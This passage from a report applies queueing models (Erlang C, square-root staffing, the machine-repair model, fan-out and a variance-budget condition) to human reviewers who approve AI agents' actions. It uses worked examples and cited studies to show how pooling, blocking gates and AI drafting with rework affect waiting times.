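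The index also helps show how far the data on model calls apply to approval gates, which receive only a small share of agents' actions. If a gate picked out a share p of the calls at random, the index would fall from I to 1 + p(I − 1). If it picked one call in a hundred, an index of 21 would fall to 1.2, and arrivals at the gate would be almost random. Some of the clustering probably survives in practice, because real approval rules don't pick at random. A task that edits production settings may need approval many times in a row, while another task never needs it.

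### Agents that work at night

When irregular arrivals are entirely predictable, it is simpler to calculate the backlog directly. Suppose agents send the standard gate 2.5 requests an hour around the clock, and the reviewer works from 9:00 to 17:00. The gate receives 60 requests a day and the reviewer can handle 80, so utilization is 75%.

Forty requests accumulate during the 16 hours when nobody is reviewing. From 9:00 the reviewer can handle 7.5 more requests an hour than arrive, so the backlog lasts until 14:20. A request that arrives just after 17:00 waits 16 hours. One that arrives at 9:00 has 40 others ahead of it and waits 4 hours.

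We can calculate the average wait with Little's law. The backlog averages 20 requests over the 16 hours of the night and 20 again over the 5 hours and 20 minutes it takes to clear, and is close to zero for the rest of the day. That totals about 427 request-hours a day, or an average of 7.1 hours for each of the day's 60 requests. Even if we count only the reviewer's working hours, the average wait is 107 minutes, compared with 18 minutes in the M/M/1 model at 75% utilization.

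How well this describes a real gate depends on what starts the agents. *Vesta* (2026), a system for scheduling model calls, takes into account that the number of active agent sessions often follows users' working hours. On the platform that Zheng and colleagues studied, calls on weekday nights fell to 17.6% of their daytime level. If the standard gate's 60 daily requests followed that pattern, about 16 would be waiting each morning, and the reviewer would need three and a half hours to clear them. But automated triggers started 36% of the platform's tasks, and those tasks were spread much more evenly over the day. A gate that mainly serves scheduled agents would be closer to the round-the-clock case.

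## Do reviewers who share one queue clear it faster?

A team can give each reviewer a separate queue or have all reviewers share one, which queueing theorists call pooling. If the separate queues were keeping up with arrivals, pooling doesn't raise throughput, but it can make the wait much shorter.

### The Erlang C formula

The M/M/1 model needs one change to cover c reviewers who share a queue. With k requests at the gate, and k no larger than c, k reviewers work at once and reviews finish at a rate of kμ. Write a for λ/μ, the number of reviewers that the requests keep busy on average. A backlog of k is then a/k times as common as a backlog of k − 1. Once the backlog reaches c, everyone is busy, and each further level is ρ times as common as the one below it, as at a gate with one reviewer. Adding up the levels at which everyone is busy, and dividing by the total for all levels, gives the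 chance that a new request has to wait:

C = (a^c/c!) / [(1 − ρ)(1 + a + a²/2! + … + a^(c−1)/(c−1)!) + a^c/c!]

This is the Erlang C formula, which *SARC* also uses for its escalation queue. Van Leeuwaarden, Mathijsen and Zwart (2017), in *Economies-of-scale in resource sharing systems*, give the average wait that follows from it:

Wq = C/(cμ − λ)

While all c reviewers are busy, the team clears requests at the same rate as one reviewer working c times as fast. A request that has to wait therefore waits 1/(cμ − λ) on average. C is the share of requests that have to wait.

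If five standard gates each receive 9 requests an hour and their reviewers share one queue, the load a is 4.5, so a^c/c! is 15.4 and the sum in the other bracket is 47.9. C is 15.4/(4.8 + 15.4), or 0.76. Spare capacity is 50 − 45 = 5 requests an hour, so the average wait is 12 minutes for requests that have to wait and about 9 minutes across all requests.

| At 90% utilization | Five separate queues | One shared queue |
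|---|---|---|
| Requests that have to wait | 90% | 76% |
| Average wait of those requests | 60 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Average wait of all requests | 54 minutes | 9 minutes |
| One request in 20 waits longer than | 2 hours 53 minutes | 33 minutes |
| Requests waiting, all five reviewers together | 40.5 | 6.9 |

Most requests still wait, but not for long. With separate queues, one reviewer can sit idle while a colleague has a backlog, which happens 41% of the time at these five gates. A shared queue prevents this because any free reviewer takes the next request. The pooled team could accept almost 49 requests an hour, 98% of its capacity, before its average wait rose back to 54 minutes. Platforms that assign posts to moderators at random give up this advantage.

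### Square-root staffing

The gain from sharing a queue grows with team size. At 90% utilization, requests wait an average of 26 minutes when two reviewers share a queue and 4 minutes when ten do. A large team can therefore run at a higher utilization than a small one and still answer as quickly.

Halfin and Whitt (1981), in *Heavy-Traffic Limits for Queues with Many Exponential Servers*, worked out how much higher. If there were always a free reviewer, the number of requests under review would follow a Poisson distribution with mean a and standard deviation √a. A load of 4 reviewers' work typically fluctuates by about 2, and a load of 100 by about 10. The spare capacity has to absorb fluctuations of that size, which leads to the square-root rule:

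c = a + β√a

β sets the quality of service. As the team grows, the chance that a request has to wait approaches 1/(1 + βΦ(β)/φ(β)), where φ and Φ are the standard normal density and cumulative distribution function. This chance is about 50% for β = 0.5, 22% for β = 1 and 3% for β = 2. The table applies the rule with β = 1 to reviewers who each clear 10 requests an hour and gives exact Erlang C values.

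| Requests per hour | Load in reviewers | Spare reviewers | Team | Utilization | Have to wait | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 67% | 28% | 51 seconds |
| 250 | 25 | 5 | 30 | 83% | 25% | 18 seconds |
| 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 110 | 91% | 24% | 9 seconds |

If the team of 6 ran at 91% utilization like the team of 110, 76% of its requests would have to wait, and the average wait across all requests would be more than 8 minutes. Running the large team at the small team's 67% utilization would be wasteful, since it would take 150 reviewers instead of 110. If the large team instead kept only 2 spare reviewers, for a total of 102, 78% of its requests would have to wait. Halfin and Whitt showed that only square-root growth in the number of spare reviewers keeps the chance of waiting from approaching zero or one as the team gets larger.

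A team that cares only about the average wait, and not about how many requests wait, needs even less spare capacity. C can't exceed 1, so the average wait is always below 1/(cμ − λ). Spare capacity of 5 requests an hour, half of one reviewer's time, keeps the average wait under 12 minutes for a team of any size. A team of 100 reviewers would then be running at 99.5% utilization. Very few managers should want to run a gate that close to capacity, because the result depends on knowing the arrival rate almost exactly.

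### Requests that don't mix

Erlang C assumes that any reviewer can take any request. Suppose that 9 of the 45 requests an hour at the five-reviewer gate affect production systems, and only one reviewer may approve them. If this specialist does nothing else, production requests wait 54 minutes, the same as at a gate with one reviewer. The other four reviewers share the remaining 36 requests an hour, which wait 12 minutes. A firm gets no benefit from pooling if one senior engineer approves everything.

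Pooling can also hurt when every reviewer can handle every request. Suppose one reviewer answers permission prompts, which take 2 minutes on average and arrive 24 times an hour. Another reads code changes, which take 42 minutes on average and arrive 8 times in 7 hours. Both reviewers are busy 80% of the time, and their review times are exponentially distributed. With separate queues, prompts wait 8 minutes on average and code changes wait 168 minutes.

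If the two reviewers share a queue and work in order of arrival, code changes and prompts both wait about 37 minutes on average. That is a large improvement for code changes. But prompts, which make up 21 of every 22 requests, wait more than four times as long as before, because both reviewers can be busy with long reviews at the same time. The average wait over all requests therefore rises from 15 minutes to 37.

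Mandelbaum and Reiman, in *On Pooling in Queueing Networks*, analyze a stronger form of pooling, in which one fast server replaces several specialized ones. They find that this can help or hurt by an arbitrarily large factor. In their result for k equally busy queues close to full use, pooling divides the average time at the gate by 2k/(1 + cs²), where cs² is the squared coefficient of variation of the mixed review times. Pooling two queues therefore increases the average time when cs² exceeds 3, and in the example it is 10.5. For five queues, the threshold is 9.

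If all five reviewers already receive the same mixture of long and short reviews, a shared queue shortens the wait even though review times vary. Uneven review times are a reason against pooling only if the separate queues kept the long and short reviews apart.

### Bursts that reach everyone

A shared queue shortens waits by letting a reviewer who would otherwise be idle take requests from a busy one, so it helps only if their busy periods fall at different times. The earlier gate received 12 requests an hour in one week and 4 in the next, and the average wait was 200 minutes of working time. If two such gates share a queue and one is busy while the other is quiet, the two reviewers receive a steady 16 requests an hour, and the average wait drops to 11 minutes. If both gates are busy in the same week, 24 requests arrive each hour but the reviewers can handle only 20, and the average wait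 is still 200 minutes.

Shared triggers such as a failed build would produce the second pattern, and so would a new model release that makes all the agents busier.

Large teams that follow the square-root rule are especially vulnerable to this. Suppose a day brings 20% more requests than planned. The team of 6 receives 48 an hour, and its average wait rises from under a minute to 2.6 minutes. The team of 110 receives 1,200 an hour but can clear only 1,100, so its backlog grows by 100 every hour. Its planners allowed for random fluctuation of only about 10%, which is what a load of 100 produces when requests arrive independently. Van Leeuwaarden and colleagues list overdispersion, meaning arrivals that vary more than independent ones would, as an emerging research topic in the field.

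### Whose queue is it?

The calculations so far also assume that people work at the same speed whether or not they share a queue. Researchers have tested this in a hospital, a supermarket and online experiments.

*The Diseconomies of Queue Pooling* (Song, Tucker and Murrell, 2013) studied the emergency department of a 162-bed hospital in northern California. Until August 2008, patients stayed in a common waiting room, and a nurse assigned them a physician only when a bed became free. After that, the nurse assigned each patient a physician on arrival, and each physician managed a fixed set of beds. The researchers compared patients' stays before and after the change, using records of 231,081 patients from 2007 to 2010. The control group was an area for less urgent cases that kept its old system.

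With separate queues, the average stay fell by 17% relative to the control group, or 39 minutes for a patient of medium severity, and the average wait fell by 9%, or 4 minutes, according to the published version of *The Diseconomies of Queue Pooling* (2015). Song and colleagues found no sign that physicians were skimping on care, as rates of X-rays and hospital admissions did not change significantly and deaths in the department did not rise. They concluded from interviews and observation that physicians responsible for their own patients and beds managed the flow of patients more actively.

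The study is weaker evidence against pooling than its title suggests. Under both systems the nurse assigned physicians in strict rotation, regardless of who was free. So although patients in the old system shared a waiting room, the next patient didn't go to the first available physician, which is the main benefit of a shared queue. The new system also gave physicians control over beds, so the queue wasn't the only thing that changed.

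In *Humans Are Not Machines*, Shunko, Niederhoff and Rosokha (2018) isolated the effect of queue structure. Their experiments had 729 participants, 248 in a laboratory and the rest online, according to Scientific American's *The Science of Getting Through a Checkout Line Faster*. Each participant played one of four supermarket cashiers, with a computer simulating the other three, and rang up carts by setting five sliders to the right prices. Customers either formed one line for all four cashiers or joined the shortest of four separate lines.

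In the online experiment with visible lines and flat pay, cashiers with their own line took a median of 15.6 seconds per cart, while those who shared one took 18.0 seconds, or 15% longer. In Purdue University's *In the Queue* (2016), Rosokha attributes this to some people feeling less accountable for a shared task and expecting others to work faster.

Other researchers could not reproduce this result. Long, Tong and colleagues (2023) ran the online version of the experiment twice, with more than double the original number of participants, and reported the results in *Replication Report for “Humans Are Not Machines”*. Their work was part of *A Replication Study of Operations Management Experiments in Management Science*, a project that retested ten prominent papers. The medians were 21.7 seconds with separate lines and 21.9 with a shared line in the first run, and 24.6 and 24.2 in the second.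 Neither difference was statistically significant.

In *Reflection on the Replication Report for "Humans Are Not Machines"* (2022), the original researchers point out that the new participants were much slower, which made the lines longer. They suggest that sharing a queue slows people down at low workloads but may not at high ones. Based on the simulated cashiers' speed and the arrival rate, utilization was roughly 85–88% in the original experiment and 93–95% in the replications. If they are right, sharing a queue would slow reviewers less at busy gates, where pooling can help most.

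Evidence from a supermarket in Shanghai counts against that suggestion. Wang and Zhou, in *Impact of Queue Configuration on Service Time*, used till records and video from a store where shared and separate checkout lines alternated side by side. Cashiers who shared a line took 10.7% longer per customer than those with separate lines of the same length, regardless of that length. But shared lines were also longer, and longer lines made cashiers speed up, which reduced the net slowdown to 6.9%.

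A slowdown of that size matters a great deal when reviewers are busy almost all the time. If the five pooled reviewers at 90% utilization took 6.9% longer per request, the average wait would rise from 9 minutes to 30, still less than the 54 minutes with separate queues. At a slowdown of about 8.6%, pooling no longer shortens the wait, and at 10.7% the team can barely keep up with arrivals. At 80% utilization, the average pooled wait stays under 9 minutes even when reviews take 10.7% longer, compared with 24 minutes with separate queues.

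How far these findings carry over probably depends on the type of request. Answering a permission prompt is a short, fixed task, like ringing up a cart. Reviewing a pull request is more like treating a patient in the emergency department, because the request may go back and forth for days and someone has to keep it moving.

### Sharing part of the work

Teams can pool just part of their reviewing capacity. In *On the Power of (Even a Little) Resource Pooling*, Tsitsiklis and Xu (2012) model many stations that each have their own queue and server. A fraction p of the total capacity is flexible and always serves the longest queue. At an approval gate with p = 0.2, one reviewer in five could always help whoever has the longest queue, or every reviewer could spend a fifth of the day doing so.

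Without flexible capacity, the average queue grows as 1/(1 − ρ) when utilization approaches 1. With any fixed amount, however small, it grows only as the logarithm of 1/(1 − ρ), with 1/(1 − p) as the base. Their formulas give these average queues per station:

| Utilization | No flexible capacity | 5% flexible | 20% flexible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 5.2 | 2.8 |
| 95% | 19 | 9.0 | 4.4 |
| 99% | 99 | 24 | 9.6 |

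Flexible capacity is so effective because it goes only where the queue is longest. At 90% utilization with 20% flexible capacity, queues of more than 5 requests practically never form. Making 5% of capacity flexible removes about three-quarters of the queue at 99% utilization but less than half at 90%, so a moderately busy team needs more cross-trained people to get most of the benefit. The formulas apply in the limit of a very large number of stations, but simulations with 100 stations came close to them.

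Where expertise is the obstacle, each reviewer can learn a few kinds of request instead of all of them. *Flexible Queueing Architectures* (2015) proves that this limited flexibility can provide both high capacity and short delays in large systems. The number of kinds each reviewer can handle has to grow faster than the logarithm of the total number of kinds. The pattern of overlaps also matters, because if two specialists can cover only for each other, nobody else can help when requests surge in both of their fields. Linking every specialty to many different reviewers avoids this. Mandelbaum and Reiman warn that badly designed partial pooling can make a stable network of queues unstable.

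Teams that want each request to have a named owner can keep separate queues and improve how they assign requests. Tsitsiklis and Xu cite a result for a rule that picks two queues at random and sends the new request to the shorter one. In a large team at 90% utilization, with 6-minute reviews, this rule cuts the average wait from 54 minutes to about 10.

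## What happens when agents must stop until they are approved?

An agent at a blocking gate cannot continue its task until it gets an answer, so it sends no new requests while it waits. In the earlier models, requests keep arriving at the same rate however long the queue is. With 20 agents behind a blocking gate, the backlog can never exceed 20. Each agent that joins the queue lowers the arrival rate, but the team loses that agent's working time while it waits.

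When agents must stop until a reviewer approves them, they form what queueing theorists call a finite-source queue, or the machine-repair model. In the original factory problem, machines run until they fail and then stand idle until a repairer fixes them. Here the agents correspond to the machines and the reviewer to the repairer.

### Ten agents at the standard gate

Suppose each agent runs for 54 minutes on average between approvals. If it never had to wait for the reviewer, it would need an approval every 60 minutes and take up 6 of those minutes. The reviewer can therefore keep up with at most

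(54 + 6)/6 = 10 agents

and ten agents get their full 10 approvals an hour only if their requests never overlap.

With random times, some requests do overlap. *Machine-repairmen problem*, a textbook chapter on production systems, derives the result for exponential run and review times. As with the backlog in the M/M/1 model, rises from k − 1 running agents to k balance falls from k to k − 1. Rises happen at the reviewer's rate, μ. Falls happen at rate k/Z, where Z is the average run time, because any of the k agents may be the next to stop. Having k agents running is therefore r/k times as common as having k − 1, where r = μZ is the average run time measured in reviews, here 9. With N agents, the share of time when all of them are running is

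p = (r^N/N!) / (1 + r + r²/2! + … + r^N/N!)

The reviewer is idle only at those times, so the number of approvals per hour is

X = μ(1 − p)

If N agents each run for an average time Z and then spend an average time W at the gate, Little's law applied to the whole cycle gives N = X(Z + W), where X is the total number of cycles the agents complete per unit time. The average time at the gate is therefore W = N/X − Z.

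With ten agents, the probability p that the reviewer is idle is 0.168, and the throughput X is 8.3 approvals an hour. Each agent's cycle takes 72 minutes on average, including 18 minutes at the gate.

| Agents | Approvals per hour | Reviewer busy | Time at the gate | Share of time agents run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 10% | 6 minutes | 90% |
| 5 | 4.8 | 48% | 9 minutes | 86% |
| 10 | 8.3 | 83% | 18 minutes | 75% |
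| 15 | 9.8 | 98% | 38 minutes | 59% |
| 20 | 9.99 | 99.9% | 66 minutes | 45% |
| 30 | 10.0 | 100% | 126 minutes | 30% |

Doubling the number of agents from 10 to 20 raises output by only a fifth. The twentieth agent adds about one approval every 130 hours, and on average 11 of the 20 agents are stopped at the approval gate.

In the M/M/1 model, agents don't wait for answers before sending more requests. Ten agents that each sent a request every 54 minutes would therefore send 11.1 an hour, and the backlog would grow without limit. When agents must stop until they are approved, the backlog averages 2.5 requests.

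A simpler calculation gives a bound that holds for any distribution of run and review times. *Bounds on Performance*, a textbook chapter on computer systems, derives it from two facts. The reviewer can't clear more than μ requests an hour, and no agent can complete a cycle faster than it would alone. In this report's notation,

X ≤ min(μ, N/(Z + 1/μ)) and W ≥ max(1/μ, N/μ − Z)

The two limits on X meet at ten agents. With 20 agents, the bound on W is 20 × 6 − 54 = 66 minutes, almost exactly the average in the table. Beyond that, each additional agent adds 6 minutes to every agent's stop. The bound is least accurate near ten agents. At ten, it allows 10 approvals an hour and a 6-minute stop, while random times produce 8.3 approvals an hour and an 18-minute stop.

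### What changes the output

Faster agents help only when the reviewer has time to spare. If a better model cuts the average run from 54 minutes to 27, five agents get 7.6 approvals an hour instead of 4.8. Twenty agents still get 10 an hour, and the average stop lengthens from 66 minutes to 93.

*Bounds on Performance* illustrates this with an insurance company that was considering new computers for its 20 sites. One candidate had much faster disks than the old machines but a slightly slower processor. The processor was the bottleneck, so this candidate would have been slower than the old machines at any site with about 15 or more active terminals.

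*Machine-repairmen problem* shows that only the average run time matters, not how much run times vary. Variation in review times does lengthen the wait, but less than at a gate where requests keep coming. With ten agents, the average wait before review is 9 minutes if every review takes 6 minutes, 12 if review times are exponential, and 19 with the earlier mixture of 2-minute and 42-minute reviews. The same three cases gave 12, 24 and 60 minutes in the M/G/1 model at 80% utilization. The effect is smaller here because an agent can never have more than nine others ahead of it.

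Pooling reviewers at a blocking gate shortens waits and also raises output, because agents that wait less run more. When arrivals are fixed, pooling only shortens waits. Two separate standard gates, each with ten agents, approve a total of 16.6 requests an hour. If the reviewers share one queue for all 20 agents, they approve 17.6. *Machine-repairmen problem* gives a larger example with 60 machines and 10 repairers. An average of 35.3 machines are running when each repairer looks after six, and 39.7 when all the repairers share the work.

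### One operator, several robots

Robotics researchers arrived at the same limit of ten by asking how many robots one person can operate at once. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, called this number the fan-out and defined it as

FO = (IE + NT)/IE

Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot performs acceptably without attention. Interaction effort (IE) is roughly how long a person needs to get it going again. If NT is 54 minutes and IE is 6 minutes, the fan-out is 10. *FleetScape* (2026), a study of controls for drone fleets, used a version of the formula to choose its test fleets of 5, 10 and 15 drones.

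A higher fan-out doesn't necessarily mean more output. Olsen and Goodrich point out that slowing a robot down can increase its neglect time. If agents took 108 minutes to do what they now do in 54, the standard gate could serve 19 of them, but it would still approve no more than 10 requests an hour.

Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* (2004) tested the formula with simulated robots. Eight people at a time raced for cash prizes to find ten targets in a maze. Each had 18 robots, more than anyone was likely to keep busy, and the researchers counted how many were moving. The average was 1.5 for robots that stopped at every obstacle. For robots that planned a route around nearby obstacles, it was 5.1, and 9.1 in a maze with fewer obstacles.

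Olsen and Wood couldn't measure interaction effort directly, so they estimated it by dividing the time a robot stayed active after a command by the measured fan-out. The estimate was about the same for all types of robot in these mazes, as the formula predicts when the controls are the same. But in another test, where slower robots let people keep more of them moving, the estimate rose by about 40% as the average number in motion went from 1.6 to 4.4. They had expected such a rise, because a person with more robots spends more time monitoring them and recalling what each was doing. If supervising many agents lengthened each review at the standard gate from 6 minutes to 8, the limit would fall below eight agents.

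Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, argued that the formula also needs to include waiting. They had 12 people each supervise four simulated military drones and timed three kinds of delay. Dealing with a drone's problem took 82 seconds on average, and waiting for the operator to finish with another drone took 35. The longest delay, averaging 264 seconds, occurred when a drone needed attention and the operator was free but hadn't noticed.

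Cummings and Mitchell added the time that drones spent in the queue or unnoticed, WT, to the interaction time, IT:

FO = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

This lowered the predicted fan-out by 36–67%, depending on the software the operators used. The drop was 36% with the most automated version, in which the drones armed and fired automatically unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds. Operators did badly with a version that warned them of busy periods ahead, because they became absorbed in rearranging the schedule and overlooked drones that needed them. Only three people used each version, so these percentages are rough.

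Counting unnoticed time as part of the interaction makes sense, because the operator could have been helping the drone. If the standard gate's reviewer lost 3 minutes per request this way, each request would take up 9 minutes, and the limit would fall from ten agents to seven. Time in the queue is harder to justify counting, because the reviewer spends it on other agents' requests, which the limit already includes. Whether to count it made little difference in this experiment, since queueing caused the smallest of the three delays.

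### Developers with several agents

Developers who run several coding agents also overlook requests. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 14 experienced users, who described sometimes finding that an agent had been waiting for an answer to a question they hadn't seen. One called such a delay "wasting my agent's time". Errors and requests for clarification needed immediate attention, but were also what users missed most consistently.

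Most of the 14 developers ran two to four agents at once, most commonly three. They typically started another agent because they were waiting for the first, and the extra work sometimes filled all of their waiting time. One developer who ran five or six agents described "pretty much always answering questions from the machine".

Long and colleagues then built a tool that plans which tasks can run in parallel and shows on one screen which agents need attention. Sixteen developers worked on two small projects, one with the tool and one without, for up to 20 minutes each. With the tool, they completed 63% more tasks per minute, and the average peak number of agents rose from 2.3 to 3.3. Their rating of how well they noticed that an agent had finished or needed them rose from 3.6 to 6.2 out of 7.

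Better noticing probably explains part of the gain, but the tool also improved planning, and the experiment can't separate their effects. It also provides little evidence about approval, because the developers did not have to review code or merge changes. The developers didn't feel significantly more in control of the agents or more successful at redirecting them.

Some developers run more agents than this. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) quotes one who keeps 3 to 8 running in a grid of terminal windows. Another writes while agents restructure code in four projects, which takes one to two hours per project. If those runs averaged 90 minutes and each then needed a 6-minute review, one person could keep up with 16 agents. If the agents stopped for review every 12 minutes, the limit would be three. Neither study reports both run times and review times, so it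 is unclear how close these developers are to their limits.

### Agents that can keep working

The loss is smaller if an agent can do something useful instead of waiting. *Cooperative Queuing Policies for Effective Human-Multi-Robot Interaction* (Raeissi and Farinelli, 2018) simulated boats that monitor water and sometimes run into trouble. Each boat learned when to ask the operator for help and when to risk carrying on alone. This cut the boats' total idle time by up to 68% compared with always waiting in the queue.

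A gate can't give agents that choice over actions that require approval. But agents also stop to ask for missing information, and then they have more options. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that share one person. Each agent needs one missing fact to finish its task. In each period, an agent can search its records for the fact or do work that doesn't depend on it. It can also send the person a question, keep working or searching while it waits, and withdraw the question if it finds the answer. The person is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period. The aim is to minimize the total cost of delays, searches, interruptions and answers.

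An agent with other work to do should sometimes ask sooner than one without. If it asks at once, the answer can arrive while it works, whereas searching would take time away from that work. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, the chance that the person has to answer rises from 50% to 75% when one unit of other work is added. So it would be a mistake to judge agents by how rarely they ask.

The person also has to choose which question to answer first. The best choice depends on which other tasks are waiting, and Wang and colleagues prove that, for this reason, no score based on a task's urgency and the chance that a search will succeed can always identify the best question on its own.

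In this example, the agents have no other work and the person is always available. Task A costs 4 for each period of delay, and a search has a 75% chance of finding its missing fact. Task B costs 1 per period, and a search has a 10% chance of finding its missing fact. Task C costs 0.5 per period, and only the person can resolve it. The table gives the lowest expected total cost for each task the person could answer first.

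| Open tasks | A first | B first | C first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6.100 | 6.135 | Not applicable |
| A, B and C | 7.650 | 7.360 | 7.860 |

With only A and B open, the person should answer A first because it is urgent. Adding C reverses that order, even though A and B haven't changed. Answering A first will probably leave both B and C still needing an answer, but if the person answers B while A's agent searches, A will probably be resolved without the person's help, leaving them free to answer C.

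Calculating the best policy exactly becomes impractical as the number of tasks grows. Wang and colleagues therefore solve the problem exactly only for each task alone and for each pair of tasks. The extra cost when two tasks share one person is their "pairwise price of shared attention". Suppose the person is available half the time, and two tasks with delay costs of 4 and 1 can only wait for answers. The less urgent task then waits two extra periods on average, so the price is 2. Their policy estimates future costs by adding the prices of all pairs to the costs of the single tasks, and picks the action with the lowest estimated total.

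In tests on 864 synthetic cases with three or four tasks each, the policy's cost was 0.07% above the optimum on average and 1.87% above it in the worst case. Its cost was 18% lower than that of always asking the most urgent question first, 29% lower than that of searching once before asking, and 31% lower than that of asking in random order.

Very little of that saving came from coordinating the agents. A policy that made the same calculation but ignored the pairwise prices was within 1.24% of the optimum on average. Coordination matters more when many agents share one person. In simulations, using the prices saved 2.3% with four tasks and 12.1% with 48.

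Wang and colleagues also had AI agents carry out purchasing tasks under each policy, with a scripted person who always answered correctly. The agents chose the correct supplier every time. Coordination made no difference when the person was always available and searching was expensive, because every policy that didn't require searching asked one question per period. When the person was available only a quarter of the time and searching was expensive, the pairwise prices saved 11% on average, but results varied widely across the ten sets of tasks. The model also assumes that the person's availability in one period is independent of their availability in the last, whereas people often answer several questions in a row.

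The result against ranking tasks individually doesn't apply to a strictly blocking approval gate. The order reversed in the example because A's agent might find its own answer, but no agent can find its own approval in the records. When searches cannot succeed and the agents have no other work left, the best order in the model is to answer the task with the highest delay cost first.

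## Can AI save human time per task and still lengthen the queue?

Bartolucci and Vivo found that AI drafts can reduce the average human time per task and still make tasks wait longer. Their queueing model describes a team that can do each task by hand, or let an AI system draft it and then review the draft. The model also includes rework. If the reviewer misses an error, someone may have to repair the damage later, which takes time that the same people could have spent on new tasks.

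In the model, the human time on an AI-drafted task is

T = r + MR

where r is the review time, M is 1 if an error escapes review and 0 if not, and R is the rework that the error causes. In their main example, review takes 30 minutes, an error escapes in 15% of tasks, and repairing it takes 2 hours 20 minutes on average. Rework therefore adds an average of 21 minutes per task, for a total of 51 minutes. Doing the task by hand takes an hour.

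Using AI saves 9 minutes per task on average, but task times vary far more. Most tasks done by hand take between 40 and 80 minutes. With AI, 85% take exactly 30 minutes and the rest average 2 hours 50 minutes. The squared coefficient of variation rises from 0.10 to 1.25.

For one reviewer and random arrivals, the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula can be written as

Wq = λE[T²] / (2(1 − λE[T]))

where E means the average and times are in hours. E[T] falls from 1 to 0.85, which leaves the reviewer more spare time. But E[T²] rises from 1.10 to 1.63, because squaring gives the long tasks extra weight. The first change shortens the wait and the second lengthens it.

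### How much unevenness the queue can absorb

Comparing the two waits gives Bartolucci and Vivo's condition for AI to shorten the queue:

(1 + cA²)/(1 + cH²) < (τH/τA)² × (1 − λτA)/(1 − λτH)

Here τH and τA are the average human times per task by hand and with AI, and cH² and cA² are the squared coefficients of variation of those times. The left side measures how much more human time varies with AI than by hand. In the example it is 2.25/1.10, or about 2.05.

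The right side is how much extra unevenness the queue can absorb, which Bartolucci and Vivo call the variance budget. Its first factor is the time saving, which counts twice because shorter tasks keep the reviewer less busy and also take less time to clear from the line. The second factor compares the reviewer's spare time with AI and without it. At 0.5 tasks an hour, AI raises spare time only from 50% to 57.5%. At 0.9 tasks an hour, AI more than doubles it, from 10% to 23.5%. The right side is therefore 1.59 at the lower load, where AI fails the test, and 3.25 at the higher load, where it passes.

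| Tasks per hour | Average wait, all by hand | Half through AI | All through AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.14 hours | 0.17 hours | 0.20 hours |
| 0.5 | 0.55 hours | 0.63 hours | 0.71 hours |
| 0.76 | 1.74 hours | 1.74 hours | 1.75 hours |
| 0.9 | 4.95 hours | 3.66 hours | 3.11 hours |
| 1.1 | Grows without limit | Grows without limit | 13.8 hours |

The waits with and without AI are equal at about 0.76 tasks an hour. Below that rate, AI lengthens the wait, but by less than 10 minutes at 0.5 tasks an hour. An AI-drafted task also takes 9 minutes less work once someone starts on it, so the total time until a task is finished is longer with AI only between about 0.48 and 0.67 tasks an hour, and never by much more than a minute. Above 0.76 tasks an hour, AI can save hours. In this example, the delay a team risks by adopting AI at a quiet gate is small compared with the time it could save at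 a busy one.

### Sending only some tasks through AI

In the model, sending only some tasks through AI, as a cautious team might, never gives a shorter wait than the better of no AI and full AI. If a share x of tasks goes through AI, E[T] and E[T²] are both linear in x. The wait is then a ratio of two linear functions, so it either rises or falls steadily as x increases, except exactly at the crossing point, where the share makes no difference.

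This result assumes that review time is fixed and that the team picks tasks for AI at random. Suppose instead that half the tasks are routine, with errors escaping in 5% of them, and half are hard, with errors escaping in 25%. The overall rate is still 15%. If the team sends only the routine tasks through AI, the average wait is 0.38 hours at 0.5 tasks an hour and 1.49 hours at 0.9, both far shorter than with no AI or full AI. Bartolucci and Vivo say that partial adoption becomes important once tasks differ.

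A team can do this only if it can tell the tasks apart beforehand, which seems feasible for code. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) studied 33,707 pull requests written by agents and predicted which would take the most effort to review, using simple features such as file types and the size of the change. By selecting 20% of them for review, the method caught 69% of the high-effort ones.

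Partial use can also make sense when AI is expensive. Montanari, Scarsini and Perchet (2026), in *Learning When to Automate*, model a chatbot that passes unresolved tasks to a person. The company chooses how much to spend on the chatbot for each type of task, and spending more makes the chatbot more likely to succeed. Suppose two tasks arrive every hour, half routine and half hard, and each would take a person an hour. At full spending, the chatbot resolves 80% of routine tasks and 40% of hard ones. The cheapest way to bring the person's work down to capacity is full spending on routine tasks and half spending on hard ones. *Customer Service Operations* (2026) similarly finds that the best design can be people only, a chatbot only, or both, depending on wages and the cost of training the chatbot.

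### Rescuing an overloaded queue

If tasks arrive faster than the team can do them by hand, some of them have to go through AI to stop the backlog from growing. For a team that supplies one hour of human time per hour, the share has to exceed

x = (λτH − 1) / (λ(τH − τA))

The minimum share of tasks that must go through AI is the excess work divided by the work that full AI routing would save. At 1.1 tasks an hour, the excess is 0.1 hours of work per hour and full routing would save 0.165, so the share must be at least 61%.

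At 61%, though, the reviewer would have almost no spare time, so a team should send a larger share through AI. The average wait is 52 hours at 70%, 26 at 80% and 13.8 at 100%. Bartolucci and Vivo allow that, once the queue is stable, sending more tasks through AI could lengthen the wait again. Under their formulas, this cannot happen if the queue is overloaded without AI. The wait is infinite at the threshold and moves in only one direction as the share rises, so it must keep falling until all tasks go through AI.

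AI saves human time only if review plus expected rework takes less time than doing the task by hand, however fast the AI produces the draft. In the example, the saving would disappear if errors escaped in 21% of tasks instead of 15%, or if each repair took an hour longer.

Managers can easily get this comparison wrong because rework often falls on another team or in a later month. A manager who counted only the 30 minutes of review would calculate that sending 18% of tasks through AI was enough to keep the queue stable. If another team does the rework, the first team's queue will be stable, but the organization will only have moved the work from one team to another.

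### Several reviewers and burstier arrivals

The model treats the team as a single reviewer, which exaggerates the harm from long tasks. In the model, a three-hour repair holds up every other task, whereas in a team that shares a queue, the other reviewers can keep working.

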